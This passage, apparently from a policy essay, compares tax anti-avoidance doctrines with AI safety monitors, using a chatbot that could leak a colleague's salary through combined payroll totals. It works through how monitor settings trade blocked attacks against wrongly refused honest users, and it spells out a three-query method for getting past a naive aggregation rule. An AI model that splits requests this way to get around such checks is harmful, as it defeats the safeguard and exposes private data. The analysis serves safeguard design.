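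The company could ignore intent and look only at what the answers reveal together. That would also catch the payroll clerk whose two totals differ only because someone has left. Ignoring intent would be a serious mistake in tax law, where a planned sale and an unexpected one can have different tax results. It matters less here because the two totals expose the leaver's pay whatever the clerk intended. The company can therefore fairly withhold an answer because of its effect, but that effect is a poor reason to discipline the person who asked.

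The mutual interdependence test is less likely to count against the clerk or the curious employee. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners had given a buyer options on three parcels at a low price and claimed charitable deductions. The IRS argued that the three transfers were interdependent. The court disagreed because the buyer could have exercised any one option alone, depending on how much money Congress provided. Similarly, a total for a ten-person team is useful on its own. A total for nine of the ten is a more unusual request, and the company could check whether managers ever make it. But anyone who splits a task carefully will choose parts that many people need, so this test is least useful against the best-planned attempts.

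The binding commitment test has almost no counterpart in AI, since asking one question never obliges anyone to ask another. Courts have seldom applied it either, according to The Tax Adviser. The closest case is a user who gives an AI agent a written five-step plan, because the provider can read the last step before the first one runs. But the user can still stop halfway, so the plan is better evidence under the end result test.

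The substantial purpose test depends on facts that the conversation doesn't contain. Anyone can easily type "I need this for the budget." The company can verify the employee's claim by checking whether the employee manages Dana's team and has a budget due that month. A public chatbot has no such records unless it verifies its users, in which case it is applying an identity rule.

Same-person aggregation carries over most easily because it does not require proof of motive. A bank adds up a customer's cash transactions, and the payroll system can compare the totals it has given to one login. Most other AI services cannot simply add up what they have given a user, because there is no obvious way to add an explanation of one laboratory step to a list of suppliers.

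The offence of splitting requires proof of purpose, and a refusal can provide some of it. Suppose the employee asks for Dana's salary, is refused and told the policy, and two minutes later asks for the two totals. The employee already knew the rule when making the second request, much as Waldemar Ratzlaf knew about the cash report from a casino official before he went round the banks. This is only evidence of purpose, because people also try again in another way after a mistaken refusal. The company can interview the employee or notice that Dana's exact pay has turned up in someone else's request for a raise, but a public provider usually has only the sequence of requests.

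In tax cases, the Tenth Circuit lets the government win on any one of the three tests for a step transaction. A provider that copied this approach would add together the errors of all three tests, just as providers that adopted one another's bans would add together their errors. If three independent tests each wrongly flagged 1% of honest users, together they would flag about 3%. A court can allow several ways to reach the same result because it hears few cases and examines each one at length.

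### When a standard is cheap to apply

The choice between an exact rule and a general standard is partly a matter of cost. Kaplow found that rules typically cost more to create and standards more to apply, so the number of decisions matters. If a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply each time, and a standard costs *S* and *s*, the rule is cheaper once the number of decisions *N* is large enough:

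$$N > \frac{R - S}{s - r}$$

Suppose a rule costs $200,000 to write and test, and $0.001 to apply to each request. A standard costs $20,000 to write. If a human reviewer applies the standard at $5 a request, the rule becomes cheaper after about 36,000 requests. If a language model applies it at $0.01 a request, the rule becomes cheaper only after 20 million.

A chatbot that gets a million requests a day on that subject would reach 20 million in less than three weeks, so high volume still favours rules for common subjects. But automation has made standards practical for many more subjects than a court could handle. For a laboratory technique that comes up 500 times a year, a standard takes far fewer resources than a rule, whoever applies it.

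Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content comes later. That assumes they can read the rule. A classifier's boundary, like a rule's content, is fixed before anyone sends a request, but users can't read it and discover it only when their requests are blocked. A provider can therefore do all the work of making a rule while giving users little of the guidance that normally justifies that work.

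It also assumes that people who understand the rule will want to comply. Publishing a rule's boundary helps honest users stay within it, but also helps attackers plan a way around it. The help to honest users probably matters more for most payroll questions, because nearly everyone who asks is honest. For a weapons question, the help to attackers may matter more, even if there are very few of them.

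Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content. A provider can therefore make a standard more predictable by adding detail. "Do not help anyone work out a colleague's pay" remains a standard if the provider adds twenty examples of permitted and forbidden totals, but employees can learn much more from it.

### How far a doctrine should reach

Cost also limits how aggressively anyone should apply a standard. Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, treats doctrines such as economic substance as ways to change the elasticity of taxable income, or how strongly reported income responds to tax rates. If a tax increase leads people to report 8% less income, partly through shelters, a stronger doctrine might cut that drop to 5%, and the tax system would raise its money with less waste.

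Anti-avoidance doctrines prevent waste, but they also cause some, because no doctrine identifies avoidance perfectly and taxpayers change what they do in response to its errors. A doctrine should therefore reach further only if the extension prevents more waste than it causes.

A provider can reason in the same way about a monitor's settings. Suppose three settings have these results for every 100 attacks:

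| Setting | Attacks stopped | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 80 | 4,000 |
| Strict | 85 | 20,000 |

If a successful attack does $2,000 of harm and a wrong refusal costs an honest user $5, moving from loose to medium prevents $40,000 of harm at a cost of $15,000. Moving from medium to strict prevents another $10,000 of harm but costs $80,000, so the provider should stop at medium. If each attack did $50,000 of harm, the strict setting would be worth its cost. Monitors for payroll gossip and nerve agents should therefore have different settings, even if they run on the same model.

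The calculation works only if the provider can compare the two kinds of loss. In tax, lost revenue and wasted effort can both be measured in money, whereas an AI provider has to put a value on rare events that might kill people. The provider also has to account for what people do when a safeguard blocks them. An honest user may spend an hour rewording a question or give up, and an attacker may switch to an open model. If the open model is nearly as good, the strict setting stops the attack at one company without preventing much harm.

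In *Economics and Economic Substance*, O'Reilly disputes the economic case for the tax doctrine itself. He argues that a deal that is profitable only after tax does not necessarily waste resources, and that economics gives no reason to think that denying the deal's tax benefits would reduce the losses taxes cause. He also thinks definitions of economic substance look reverse-engineered. A monitor trained on past attacks carries the same risk, because if most past attackers used new accounts, it may treat any new account as suspicious.

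Tax scholars are unlikely to settle their dispute by experiment, because no government can easily run the same economy with and without the doctrine. But an AI provider can send the same attacks and honest requests through two settings and count what each one stops.

### A tax benefit can be taken back

The Trues claimed their deductions on their 1989 and 1990 tax returns. The Tenth Circuit ruled in September 1999 and even then sent part of the case back to the trial court. Liberty Global completed Project Soy in December 2018 and lost its appeal in April 2026.

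The government could wait because it was holding the money. Both taxpayers had paid the tax and then sued for a refund, so each extra year cost them more than it cost the Treasury. The curious employee is in the opposite position from the taxpayers. Once the second total is on the screen, the employee knows what Dana earns, and no later ruling can undo that, though a penalty may discourage the next person.

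A provider that wants to protect Dana has to decide before it answers, usually within seconds and on much weaker evidence than a court would accept. Sometimes it can withhold the answer first and decide later, as in a refund case. The payroll chatbot, for example, might hold an unusual total until a manager approves it, since most budgets can wait an hour. A service that answers millions of strangers can delay only a very small share of requests this way.

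### Knowing what happened and knowing why

Courts can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, but sometimes they don't need to. *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* (Federico and Marshall, 2026) points out that Liberty Global, unlike taxpayers in other recent economic substance cases, made a concession about why it had carried out the transactions. AI providers can't count on users to volunteer their reasons.

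An AI provider may know more than a tax authority about what someone did, though. It can have the exact text and time of every request, while the IRS starts from a tax return and has to reconstruct the transactions in an audit. Purpose and identity are harder for the provider to establish. It can prove that one account asked for two totals, but not why the user wanted them or whether a colleague was looking at the same screen.

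This difference should affect how a provider uses each test. Same-person aggregation and the version of the end result test that doesn't require intent need only the log, so a machine can apply them in time to withhold an answer. Substantial purpose and the offence of splitting need facts from outside the log, so they are better suited to decisions that can wait for a person to investigate, such as suspending an account.

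### Advice beforehand and reasons afterwards

A taxpayer can pay an adviser to assess a plan before carrying it out, and the adviser can work from statutes, cases and official rulings. The Trues had more guidance than most taxpayers. In a published 1968 ruling, the IRS accepted that ranchland and producing oil and gas leases were similar enough to swap without immediate tax. The Trues had also won an earlier case, in which a jury found real business purposes behind a similar royalty arrangement in the 1970s.

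Neither settled the matter. The IRS looked at the whole series of transfers, not just the swap. The trial court decided that legal principles had changed since the earlier verdict, and the Tenth Circuit held that the family should have raised that verdict in its refund claim. Advance guidance reduces the risk that a standard creates but doesn't remove it, even for people who can afford good lawyers.

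Chatbots often refuse requests without explaining why. This secrecy has a purpose, because an attacker can learn from a detailed reason what to change, but how much they learn depends on the rule. "This total, combined with an earlier answer, would reveal one person's pay" helps them very little, since they cannot change the arithmetic. If the reason is "Your request contains a word on our list", they learn nearly everything they need to get around the rule. It is therefore safer to explain refusals honestly under a rule about what answers reveal than under a rule about wording.

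### Too much discretion or too many loopholes

Critics of broad standards object that whoever applies them can keep extending them. After *Liberty Global*, a litigator at the National Taxpayers Union predicted that the IRS would become "more aggressive", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026).

Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* reports that the IRS treats the lack of any meaningful pre-tax profit as a sign that a transaction has no economic substance, and that the firm has seen the IRS use this argument against people claiming certain tax credits. Those credits often exist because the investments they reward would lose money without them. The majority in *Liberty Global* made an exception for benefits that Congress has "explicitly authorized", but Steptoe finds little comfort in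 this because Congress does not write exemptions from the doctrine into its tax laws.

A monitor can make the same mistake by treating a security engineer's interest in attacks as suspicious when studying attacks is the engineer's job. The user also has less protection than the taxpayer, because the IRS has to persuade a judge, while a provider writes the standard, applies it and hears any complaint. People who can't predict the provider's decisions may stop asking legitimate questions, and those who depend on one account for their work have the most reason to be careful.

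People design around exact rules, which is the case against relying on them. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit. The government rewrote the rule in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new version, and in 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too.

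The payroll company would have the same experience. Suppose it allows any total that covers at least five people, provided that no two totals differ by only one name. That stops the original subtraction. Now take eight of Dana's nine teammates and divide them into two groups of four, one earning $310,000 altogether and the other $330,000. The employee asks for three totals:

- Dana and the first group: $400,000
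- Dana and the second group: $420,000
- Both groups without Dana: $640,000

The first two totals add up to $820,000 and count Dana twice. Subtracting the third leaves $180,000, so Dana earns $90,000. Every total covers at least five people, and any two differ by at least five names. The company could raise its limits again, but it would then refuse more ordinary budget questions.

A better rule for these totals is for the system to treat each one as an equation and refuse any new total that, combined with the earlier ones, would let someone solve for a single salary. It should also count the employee's own pay as known. This rule is exact and comes very close to the purpose of the policy, but nobody can write such equations for requests about chemistry or computer security.

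### A clear rule with a standard behind it

The payroll company could combine the two approaches, as tax law does by keeping the economic substance doctrine behind its detailed provisions.

The rule would apply to every request automatically. The chatbot would give any total that covers at least five people unless the equations showed that the total, combined with everything that login had already received, would reveal one person's pay. Employees could read the rule, and when the chatbot refused a request, it would tell them that the combination was the problem.

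The standard would forbid anyone to combine permitted answers to learn a colleague's pay. It would cover cases the equations miss, such as when two colleagues each ask for one total and compare answers. A person would apply it after reviewing evidence of purpose and hearing the employee's explanation, and the employee could appeal. The company might also borrow from the British rule and act only where nobody could reasonably regard the requests as ordinary work. That would protect the clerk, but the company would not act on some real attempts.

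This arrangement partly addresses each objection. Staff can rely on the rule for everyday questions, and someone who finds a gap in it can't be sure of keeping the job. It also uses the less certain judgement where a mistake is easiest to correct, since the company can restore a suspended account but can't take back an answer.

The standard deters users more when they have more to lose. An employee could lose a salary and a reputation, and a verified security firm could lose access that took weeks to obtain. Someone with a free account under a false name can open another, and will probably have the second account's total before any reviewer sees the first. Nearly all the protection against such users has to come from the automatic rule, so a provider has good reason to make that rule stricter for them than for people it can identify.
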